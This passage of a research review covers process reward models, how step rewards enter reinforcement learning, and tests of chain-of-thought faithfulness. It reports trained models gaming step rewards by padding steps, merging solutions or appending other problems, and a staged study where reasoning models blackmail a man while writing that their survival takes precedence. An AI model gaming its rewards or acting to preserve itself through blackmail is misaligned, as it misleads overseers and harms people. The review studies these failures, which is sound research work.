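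**Earlier verdicts.** Khalifa and colleagues noticed that once ThinkPRM had judged a step incorrect, it became more likely to reject later steps. One real error could then cause a run of false alarms in a trace that corrects itself. The training data may contribute, because labellers for PRM800K mostly stopped at the first error and so provided few examples of a good step after a bad one.

**Unfamiliar subjects.** Judges don't always do worse on subjects they weren't trained on. ThinkPRM was trained only on mathematics, but it also did better than the classifier at choosing answers to physics questions (by 8 percentage points) and programming problems (by 4.5). These leads amount to about seven of the 86 physics questions and nine of the 200 programming problems. On DeltaBench, Qwen's smaller mathematics PRM was worst at code, but it did better on science and general reasoning than on mathematics.

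The reasoning models that He and colleagues tested were worse at judging their own traces than other models' traces. The gap was largest for DeepSeek-R1, at 36%. Part of that gap may arise because R1's traces are harder for any judge. Only 3.1% of R1's errors were calculation errors, the easiest kind to spot, compared with 17.9% for QwQ.

**Right answers.** A judge might accept a faulty step because the solution ends in the right answer. Training on outcomes can push a PRM towards grading the answer instead of the steps. When Jia and colleagues trained a PRM to predict the outcome from the lowest-scoring part of a solution, it soon gave meaningful scores only at the end of the solution.

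ProcessBench has enough flawed solutions to test other judges for this bias. By its published counts, 521 of them end in right answers and 1,700 in wrong ones, but the standard score combines the two groups. Comparing judges' accuracy on each group would be a start, although errors that don't affect the final answer may be harder to spot anyway. A cleaner test would be to change only the final answer of a flawed solution and check whether the judge's verdict on the earlier steps changes.

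### Beyond the first error

Several judges took both ProcessBench and DeltaBench, which gives some idea of whether skill at finding the first error carries over to long traces:

| Judge | ProcessBench | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.7 | 27.7 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 24.9 |

The two columns use different formulas, so only the rankings are comparable. The best judge on ProcessBench comes fourth on DeltaBench, behind a small model that did very poorly on ProcessBench.

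Some of this reversal comes from how the tests are built. Llama-3.1-8B accepted at most about 6% of the error-free solutions in any ProcessBench subset, which greatly lowered its score. He et al. selected traces that were likely to contain errors, so DeltaBench penalizes a judge much less for flagging sections freely. They also treated a PRM's score as flagging an error only if it was at least one standard deviation below the average, which limits how many errors a PRM can find. The table is good evidence that a ProcessBench score doesn't predict a DeltaBench score, but weaker evidence that o1-mini can't follow a long trace.

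False alarms are a bigger problem in long traces because each added step is another chance for one. Suppose a judge has an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each sound step. It will accept an error-free seven-step solution 87% of the time, but an error-free 150-step trace only 5% of the time. *StepWiser* reports that most open reasoning models write more than 150 steps when steps are divided at blank lines, but it did not test its judge on such traces because of limited computing resources.

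The first error may also be the wrong one to look for. A judge that flags the puzzle's false subtraction and stops there would get full marks on ProcessBench without examining the algebra behind the answer. In real traces, the first error is often in an attempt that the model later abandons. Yang and colleagues found that PRMs can also reject solutions whose errors the model has already corrected.

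Some newer PRMs learn from the long trace and the final response together, with scores for individual steps and for the whole. Evaluations of these PRMs have mostly measured whether the scores help select training data or answers, which shows little about how well they find faulty steps.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, change what the judge has to predict. Their PRM estimates whether the reasoning still contains an unresolved error after each step. It gives every step a probability $\alpha_t$ of breaking sound reasoning and a probability $\beta_t$ of repairing faulty reasoning. If $g_t$ is the chance that the reasoning is sound after step $t$, then

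$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,\beta_t.$$

Suppose $g$ is 1 after the puzzle's opening guess. If the false subtraction has a break probability of 0.9, $g$ falls to 0.1. If the retraction has a repair probability of 0.9 and a break probability of 0.02, $g$ rises to about 0.91. Conditional Reward Modeling, described earlier, can't represent such a recovery.

Gan and colleagues' PRM improved on Qwen's by 5.6% on average in beam search. But its step labels come from PRM800K, so it has to learn about repairs mostly from whether the final answer was right. It also has only one state for the whole trace, which may not be enough when a model works through several cases and only one contains an error.

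To test whether these judges can handle branching, researchers would need complete traces from current reasoning models, labelled as carefully as those in ProcessBench. Labellers would mark each error and what relied on it, as in the experiment proposed for open-ended tasks. They would also mark sound guesses, plans and rechecks, so that researchers could count how often a judge wrongly flags each one. About half the traces should contain no errors, so that a judge can't do well by flagging everything.

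Researchers could then remove the abandoned attempts from a copy of each trace, leaving only what the answer depends on, and run the judge on both versions. If the judge finds the errors in the short version but misses them in the full one, the extra text is causing the misses. Replacing the abandoned attempts with the same amount of irrelevant but correct text would show whether the cause is branching or just length.

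## Does rewarding steps train better reasoners?

The best-of-N results don't show whether training on the same step scores would produce a better reasoner. In training, the model keeps adjusting to whatever the judge rewards, so if the judge slightly overrates one kind of step, the model learns to write more steps of that kind.

### Similar answers, fewer flawed solutions

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, done at DeepMind. The team had a 70-billion-parameter model solve grade-school word problems, then measured how often its final answer was wrong and how often human raters found a wrong step in a solution with a right answer.

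For outcome supervision, the model started from five worked examples and learned from those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. For process supervision, it imitated solutions written by people. Some versions added a reward model, either to choose among 96 samples or to supply the training signal as well. The error rates in per cent were:

| What the model learned from | How the team chose among samples | Wrong answers | Flawed solutions among right answers |
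|---|---|---|---|
| Its own right answers | most common answer | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human solutions | most common answer | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Its own right answers | outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Its own solutions with the best outcome-model scores | outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Human solutions | outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Human solutions, then step scores | process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

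Process and outcome supervision gave similar answer accuracy, but process supervision left far fewer flawed solutions. One outcome-trained model got the right number of face masks after writing that "there are 2 days in a day". The rates of flawed solutions are rough, since raters checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The reported 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if both raters had to object to a step and 31.7% if one was enough.

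The result in the fourth row is surprising because that model's reward model learned only from final answers, with no step labels. Such reward models still agreed with human step labels on 85% of steps, but agreed with the answer labels they were trained on for only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than computing the answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect deliberately. It trains a judge that writes a verdict on each step and then on the answer, but is rewarded only for the verdict on the answer. Training with 3,200 labelled traces made a four-billion-parameter model a strong judge on ProcessBench.

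Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may depend on wrong steps rarely leading to right answers. This condition holds much better for grade-school problems than for olympiad problems.

### How a step reward enters training

Reinforcement learning makes each piece of text more or less likely according to its advantage. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, write the update as

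$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})\, A_t\Big], \qquad A_t = \sum_{s \ge t} \gamma^{\,s-t}\, r(y_s) - b.$$

Here $\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to a token or step $y_t$ after the earlier text, and $r$ is the reward. The discount $\gamma$ can reduce the weight of later rewards, and the baseline $b$ is often the average reward of several responses. With an outcome reward, $r$ is zero until the end, so every step gets the same credit if there is no discounting. With step rewards, each step gets its own reward plus those of all later steps.

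Adding up the rewards from each step onward can give a wrong step more credit than a valid one. The invented scores used earlier for the two-digit puzzle were 0.95, 0.10, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98. Without discounting, the false subtraction in step 2 gets a total of 3.90 before the baseline is subtracted, while the algebra in step 4 gets 2.90, simply because it comes later. Padding such as "27 + 0 = 27" could add almost a full point to the total of every step before it.

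*Stop Summation* (2025) replaces the sum with the minimum over the current and later steps. The false subtraction then gets 0.10, the algebra gets 0.95, and a true but useless line gains nothing. The guess of 27 also gets 0.10 because the error follows it, but the retraction keeps its 0.90.

Developers usually combine step rewards with an answer reward. The simplest way is a weighted average,

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}.$$

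*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* counts step scores toward the reward only when the final answer is right. This keeps wrong responses from earning reward for steps that only look good. But the model also gets no credit for sound steps in a failed attempt, where a reward based only on the final answer gives it the least information to learn from.

### Easy steps and other exploits

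Averaging the step scores doesn't prevent padding. Adding nine trivial lines to the puzzle trace would raise its share of valid steps from 0.83 to 0.93. Putting the whole solution into one step would give a score of 1.0 if the judge accepted it. *ScalePRM* reports both exploits in training runs, where some models split simple operations into many steps and others put the whole solution into one. In a third exploit, models appended another problem to their response, and the judge graded that one instead. Training rewards were at their maximum while test accuracy fell to nearly zero.

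In *Stop Summation*, summed rewards favoured steps that resembled thinking, so the model wrote more of those steps and made fewer attempts at a solution. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Conditional Reward Modeling, found that models trained with ordinary process reward models (PRMs) filled their output with repetition, and their reward rose quickly while accuracy declined. Judge models can also learn to exploit their rewards. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a judge model gained reward by repeating the same criticism.

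A model can also learn to exploit step rewards meant to teach good habits. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), step rewards taught a video-editing agent to inspect its material and reflect on its work. Later in training, it kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight of the step rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this. The average score on three types of task was then 0.568, against 0.559 for answer rewards alone, so the fix helped mainly by avoiding harm.

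### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues designed their step reward to teach the model something that the answer reward doesn't. If $\pi$ is the model in training and $\mu$ is the model that completes the rollouts, the effective reward for step $a$ from the point $s$ is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a).$$

An answer reward already measures the Q-value on average, so anything new has to come from the completer's advantage.

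The completer $\mu$ has to be a different model from $\pi$, the one being trained. Subtracting the value $V^{\pi}(s)$ as a baseline doesn't change the average update, and it turns the first term into $A^{\pi}$. If $\mu$ and $\pi$ are the same, the total is $(1+\alpha)A^{\pi}$, so the step reward only makes the same update larger. A completer that succeeds from every point doesn't help either. When the reward was a strong completer's chance of success, the model learned to rephrase the question instead of solving it.

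With a suitable completer, Gemma models with two and nine billion parameters became over 7% more accurate on MATH problems than with outcome rewards alone, and training was about six times as sample-efficient. The two-billion-parameter model was the best completer for both, although the models in training soon surpassed it.

Progress rewards probably help by improving exploration. An answer reward discourages every step of a failed solution, including a promising start, whereas a progress reward can still encourage that start. The smaller model trained with answer rewards also came to produce less varied solutions. Given 64 or more attempts at a problem, it was less likely to succeed at least once than the fine-tuned model from before reinforcement learning. However, these models wrote short solutions, so it is unclear how well progress rewards work on long traces.

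### Step rewards from answer labels

PRIME, the method from Cui and colleagues, avoids both step labels and extra rollouts. It trains a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, to predict whether the answer is right, and compares it with a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reward for each token is

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

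A token's reward is about $0.69\beta$ if the reward model assigns it twice the probability that the reference model does, and about $-0.69\beta$ if it assigns half. These rewards add up to the score for the whole response. Training fits only this total to the answer labels, and the token rewards are a by-product. PRIME also keeps retraining the reward model on the newest responses, so that the main model has less chance to exploit outdated scores.

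After the same number of training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 41.0% across the benchmarks with PRIME, compared with 36.9% with outcome rewards alone. PRIME was also 2.5 times as sample-efficient.

PRIME therefore improves how training distributes credit, but it does not independently check whether steps are valid. If "27 is 3 cubed, so the digits differ by 3" reliably led to 36, nothing in PRIME would discourage it. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which developed the theory, found that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement. Those labels come from rollouts, and so ultimately from answers too, so the test provides little evidence about the value of human labels.

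### Grading whole proofs

DeepSeek had given up on step rewards for R1, but a theorem often has no short answer to check. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a model by rewarding the rigour of entire proofs. A verifier model lists the problems in a proof and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. The verifier learned from proofs scored by mathematicians.

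At first, the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the problems it reported. DeepSeek therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward became the product of its accuracy and the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores.

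The proof writer also has to grade its own work. If $s$ is the verifier's score, $s'$ the writer's own score and $m$ the meta-verifier's rating of the self-review, a correctly formatted response earns

$$R = 0.76\, s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\, m.$$

With $m = 1$, the possible rewards include:

| Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
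| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw in its proof than for denying it, and the highest for fixing it. The reward is a single number, but it depends on every step of the submitted proof. It covers the finished proof and the self-review but, like a Lean check, ignores the false starts that came before.

With a large search, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The search started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 reviews of each proof, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The results show that a model can learn from grades for rigour, but they don't show how much of this model's success came from those grades.

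Lean can identify the step where a proof fails, which a grade for the whole proof doesn't show. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) adds a reward for each command in a proof to the reward for completing it. It uses strict first-error labelling, which suits a formal proof better than a reasoning trace because a later line of the proof can't retract an earlier error.

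Step rewards beat outcome-only training in most of the settings tested, but the gains over the original models were modest, even with a judge that makes practically no mistakes about individual steps. With 64 attempts per problem on the MiniF2F benchmark, one seven-billion-parameter prover improved from 56.7% to 59.2% and another from 57.2% to 57.8%. On the ProofNet benchmark, the first fell from 19.1% to 19.0% and the second rose from 17.7% to 18.5%.

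### A controlled comparison on a small model

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) varied the reward and kept the other training settings fixed. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on grade-school problems. The process reward was the share of steps whose results matched those in a reference solution, with a penalty for very long responses.

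| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Share of valid traces |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.13 | 0.56 |
| Process only | 63.73 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 process, 0.1 outcome | 61.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 process, 0.5 outcome | 57.40 | not reported |
| 0.1 process, 0.9 outcome | 49.30 | not reported |
| Outcome only | 53.75 | 0.40 |

In the paper's experiments, process-only training produced the most right answers but the fewest valid traces, the reverse of what Uesato and colleagues' results would suggest. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which states that process-only training improves the steps. The traces were too long, and only 64% of their steps earned a reward, compared with 77% for outcome-only training. Adding a small share of outcome reward raised trace validity to 0.60 and lowered accuracy by less than three points.

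The validity figures come from 45 questions, so 0.22 is 10 valid traces and 0.60 is 27. A gap that large is unlikely to come from the choice of questions, but each condition had only one training run, and another run might produce a different model. The dip at 0.1 process could come from a real conflict between the rewards, as the researchers suggest, or from a bad run.

The process reward also measured something narrower than validity, since a correct solution by another route could lose reward. The last result in a reference solution is normally the answer, so "process only" included some outcome reward. The untrained model was scored on answers given without written steps, so part of every gain may come from learning to write them. A model this small also makes many basic errors that a leading model wouldn't, and it may be worse at finding loopholes.

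### Larger models and longer traces

The clearest 2026 result on a very large model concerns proofs. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, on 9,597 problems with responses of up to 131,072 tokens. They used DeepSeek's reward for proofs without its self-review part. Performance on 133 test problems, graded by GPT-5.5, improved rapidly.

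A system built from this model and two other versions of Nemotron, with no formal prover, then scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. The system's verifier and a separate panel of models both put the score at about 32, because they gave the proofs of two problems more credit than the official graders, who awarded one point for each. If different model judges miss the same errors, adding more judges like them won't help, and a reward based on their verdicts would encourage the same flawed proofs.

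For problems with checkable answers, the 2026 evidence comes from much smaller models. *ProcessThinker* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos, using step rewards from rollouts. Average accuracy rose from 56.3% to 59.7%, and process-only rewards beat both outcome-only rewards and an even mix of the two. Gan and colleagues got their best results by combining step labels with answer labels, but they used the combined labels to train the PRM, not as separate rewards.

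### When step rewards are worth it

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. Later results mostly support this rule. In a proof, the answer is the argument itself, so the reward has to depend on the steps. When problems have checkable answers and the model already solves them fairly often, answer rewards can greatly improve its performance, as DeepSeek-R1 showed. Step rewards may speed up training, but the developer also has to guard against padding and other exploits, so it is sensible to keep some answer reward or phase out the step reward.

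Step rewards can help more when the model rarely succeeds. If every response to a question is wrong, the model learns nothing from an outcome reward. A progress reward can still favour the responses that start better, if the completer sometimes reaches a correct answer from those starts.

Tasks without checkable answers, such as advice or long reports, need some judgement of quality, and step rewards are a natural way to provide it. But step rewards are also most dangerous on these tasks, because no answer check can reveal that the model has learned to score well with the judge without reasoning well. The evidence from proofs is encouraging, though proofs have unusually clear standards. Developers who use traces for monitoring also have to consider whether step rewards make the traces show less of the model's actual reasoning.

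We still lack a comparison of reward schemes on a single large reasoning model that writes long traces. The memory and compute required are a major obstacle. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) reports that full rollouts needed so much of both that its outcome-reward training was limited to small models. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) notes that earlier work on rollout-based step rewards mainly used non-reasoning models.

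Such a study would train copies of the model on answer rewards, validity rewards, progress rewards and a mixture, with several runs of each. Every scheme would get the same total compute, including what the judges use. Cui and colleagues estimate that rollout-based labels take about ten times as many rollouts as sampling whole responses, so the model trained only on answer rewards should get that extra compute for more training. People who don't know which scheme produced a trace would then grade its steps and its answer, on both checkable and open-ended problems. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that PRMs should be evaluated by their effect on the models they train, as this study would do.

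## Do the written steps produce the answer?

A trace can explain why a model gave an answer only if its steps are faithful, meaning that they helped produce the answer. Steps can be valid without being faithful, because a model may reach its answer before it writes them.

### What each test can show

Researchers test whether the written steps affect the answer by changing the steps and checking whether the answer changes. They can also try to read the answer from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

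| Test | What researchers do | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | cut the trace short and force an answer | whether the text so far is enough for the answer | the model might have changed its mind later |
| Error insertion | put a mistake into a step and let the model continue | that the answer depends on the step, if it follows the mistake | the model may notice the mistake and repair it |
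| Paraphrase | reword the steps | whether the exact wording matters | doesn't test the content |
| Filler | replace the steps with dots | whether extra computation alone helps | the model may never have learned to use dots |
| Resampling | have the model write a different step and finish from there | whether the step changed where the model ended up | the model may write the same idea again later |
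| Probe | train a small classifier to read the answer from activations | when information about the answer is present | the model may not be using that information |

Truncation and resampling can give different estimates of how much a step matters. Suppose that in the two-digit puzzle, 80% of rollouts from the bare question reach 36, but the model is right only 10% of the time if it has to answer at once (both figures are invented). Truncation would then attribute most of the success to the algebra in step 4, because the answer is hard to get without it. Resampling would show a gain of only 0.2 from the algebra, because the model would usually have found it anyway.

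Even a step that affects the answer may not be faithful. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the tokens in a trace carry the state of a computation from one pass through the model to the next. Their role in that computation need not match what they mean to a reader.

### The first tests, on short chains

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues ran the first four tests on a 175-billion-parameter model at Anthropic. It was not a reasoning model, and its chains averaged four sentences. The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% on algebra word problems.

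One of the algebra problems says that 30% of a population own a TV and that 24% of those own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in a step of the model's reasoning, the model calculated 6% instead of the correct 7.2%. Since 6% wasn't among the options, it chose 4.67%, so its answer depended on the altered step.

Replacing the chain with dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording it made almost no difference. For this model, neither the extra computation nor a code hidden in the wording explained why reasoning helped. A step can also affect the answer without improving it. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the chain more than they did in any other task except algebra.

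Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's. In a separate test of addition problems, models relied on their reasoning less on easier ones. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning, so the tests can rule out some kinds of unfaithfulness but can't prove that a chain is faithful.

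### Finding the sentences that matter

A reasoning model may write hundreds of sentences, and perhaps only some of them affect the answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the influential sentences in 20 traces by a 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. The traces averaged 144 sentences and covered ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

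For each sentence $S$, the researchers sampled 100 rollouts that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote something else, $T$, in its place. They counted only replacements with a different meaning, and compared the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

Here $A$ is the answer when the sentence stays and $A'$ is the answer when it doesn't. The score is zero if $A$ and $A'$ have the same distribution. Suppose 80% of rollouts reach 36 when the puzzle's retraction stays, 50% reach 36 when the model writes something else, and all other rollouts in both cases reach 27. The retraction's importance is then about 0.22. Unlike a step's advantage, this score counts any shift between answers, including a shift from one wrong answer to another.

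Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt scored highest. Calculations scored lower, although they had ranked first when the researchers forced an answer after each sentence. In one trace, the model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that each of the five digits takes four bits, for a total of 20. At sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal instead, and the share of correct rollouts rises sharply. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't reveal the decision's importance because the model hasn't yet done the conversion. It later gets 419,430, works out that this takes 19 bits, notices the conflict with 20, and explains that leading zeros don't count.

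These results support paying special attention to choices. But this score, like advantage, can be low for a calculation the model would do in every rollout, even if the answer depends on getting it right.

Resampling also fails if the model drops an idea and then brings it back later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace. They used a staged scenario in which a model can blackmail a man over an affair. Four reasoning models sometimes wrote lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These lines typically took only one to four attempts to remove, and removing them barely changed how the models acted, so survival was probably not the motive. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had more effect.

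### Tests that change what they measure

Macar and colleagues also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences the researchers wrote or took from other traces had little effect, but sentences with similar meanings that the model produced at that point in its own trace had much larger effects. Some of these eliminated the blackmail. Inserting text that doesn't fit the trace can therefore make the steps look less influential than they are.

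In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found a possible reason by having gpt-oss-20b add three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the trace reaches 511 and then adds 30. If the researchers change 511 to 611, a model that relies on the text should write 641 next. Across five kinds of step, the model followed the altered number only 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it ignored the altered sum about half the time.

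The researchers then looked at attention, the mechanism that controls how much each token draws on earlier ones. For one of the additions, the model followed the altered number 21.1% of the time. When they forced it to use attention patterns from unaltered runs, the rate rose to 73.3%. With patterns from other altered runs, the rate was only 14.7%, so forcing a pattern on the model doesn't by itself explain the rise.

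The model therefore seems to detect the error and rely less on the altered text. It may still rely on the same step when it is unaltered. The 73.3% isn't a clean measure of ordinary reliance, because forcing the attention pattern also removes some of the model's ways to recover. But the experiment is a good reason not to conclude that a model ignores its steps just because it recovers from a planted error. The models tested by von Recum and colleagues usually recovered from such errors.

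### Where the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used truncation to find the point at which a model settles on its answer. They cut traces after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$ in whatever answer it gave after sentence $i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

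$$i^* = \underset{1 \le i \le n}{\arg\max}\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

The researchers tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model on mathematics, logic grids and science questions. The change was usually abrupt. In gpt-oss-20b's mathematics traces, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Before the boundary, models sometimes assigned high confidence to other answers and then dropped them. After it, they kept hedging and rechecking, but their answer when forced to give one stayed essentially the same.

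In the puzzle, the boundary would probably come at step 4, since the two equations are easy to solve by then. The model doesn't state its choice until step 6, so a judge who looks for the choice there would look too late.

To test the boundary, the team altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems. Altering 20% of the numbers before the boundary left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for numbers after it. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The test is somewhat biased toward supporting the boundary, because the model could still use the intact earlier reasoning when the later numbers were wrong, but had nothing else to use when the earlier ones were wrong. The later text also had some effect, since altering half its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, although the model may just have been copying an altered statement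 of its answer.

The definition also relies partly on hindsight. If a late check had overturned the answer, the largest rise in confidence might have come later, and the check would have counted as meaningful reasoning. A check that finds no error doesn't change the answer in that trace, but it can still be worth doing because its result isn't known in advance.

Stopping the model at the boundary tests whether it needs the later steps. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect the boundary as the model wrote, and stopping there shortened traces by up to 55%. They describe the loss of accuracy as negligible, but some of their results show larger losses. On the mathematics test, gpt-oss-20b kept 89% of its full accuracy with a 39% cut, and 98% with a more cautious 26% cut. On logic grids, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% with a cut of only 6%. The probe sometimes stopped the model before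 the boundary, so that loss doesn't prove that the steps after it mattered.

### Reasoning after the model has settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if still working it out. They compared three ways to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b from a partial trace: a probe, a forced answer, and a second model that read the trace and reported whether the text had indicated an answer.

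On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final answer accurately long before the reader could. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, though the probe's confidence in the final choice was over 90% from the start. On the harder GPQA Diamond, the accuracy of all three methods rose gradually.

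The researchers measured the mismatch between how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose during the trace, where zero means they rose at the same rate. For R1, the mismatch was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The two benchmarks differed less for gpt-oss-120b, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond.

Scalena and colleagues instead found that the model family mattered more than the task. One likely reason is that they left out questions a model could answer correctly without reasoning, where performative reasoning should be most common.

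The studies also differ on how to interpret a model's written doubts. In R1's MMLU traces, backtracking, reconsidering and sudden realisations made up 4.5% of steps in most traces, but only 2.0% in those where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such steps reflect real uncertainty. They probably do on average, but they still appear in traces where the probe stayed confident, so a judge can't assume that every "wait" marks a real change of mind. The researchers also found that neither the written doubts nor the shifts in the probe's confidence consistently came first.

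### Decorative on easy problems, needed on hard ones

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the effect of difficulty with inserted errors. They took chains that had led to right answers, altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. The alterations included changed numbers, confident assertions of a wrong answer, and reversed conclusions. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer. The share of continuations that followed the error, in per cent, was:

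| Model | School mathematics | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Gemma's normal accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it followed errors more often on the sets where it was less accurate. Within MMLU, the share of cases in which it followed the error ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for a set of questions on global facts.

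The table doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of the kind of error, because only the school problems had altered numbers. Jia and Mu therefore tested the missing combinations on Gemma. Verbal errors in school problems changed the answer 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers in hard multi-step arithmetic changed it 64.5% of the time. In a statistical model of all 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8%.

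The kind of error still matters in some cases. Verbal errors in the same hard arithmetic changed the answer only 18.6% of the time. People who checked a random subset also found that the automatic labels overstated the effect on BIG-Bench Hard. They counted 24% of the continuations there as following the error, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The order of the three sets stayed the same, with 15% for MMLU and none for school mathematics.

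"Decorative" may be too strong a word for the steps on easy problems, because a model that ignores a wrong number may have recalculated it, and might have used the right number if it had been there. The only reasoning model in the study also doesn't fit the pattern neatly, since it followed fewer errors on MMLU than on school mathematics. Jia and Mu attribute this partly to its training in checking its own work and partly to how they selected its traces.

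One concern is that on hard tasks an error will affect the answer before a monitor can intervene. This is a problem when an agent acts immediately, but a judge who reads the finished trace can still reject the answer. Judging the steps is most useful when the model follows them to reach its answer.

### Does influence fade along the chain?

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report that steps lose their influence towards the end of a chain. They corrupted one step, cut off the rest, and measured the margin $m$ by which the model favored the right answer over the best alternative:

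$$\text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}.$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If it rises to 6, the score is -50 because corrupting the step made the model more confident. Gemma-2-9B averaged -52.5 on a set of artificial logic problems while getting 99% of them right, so its answers there evidently didn't depend on the written chain being correct.

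The researchers define a "reasoning horizon" as the step where corruption does the most damage, and place it 70% to 85% of the way through the chain. But their results range from about 63% to the last step, and after the last step there is no later text whose influence could fade. A small drop after cutting the chain is also hard to interpret, because the earlier steps may already have been enough, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. None of the three models tested was a reasoning model.

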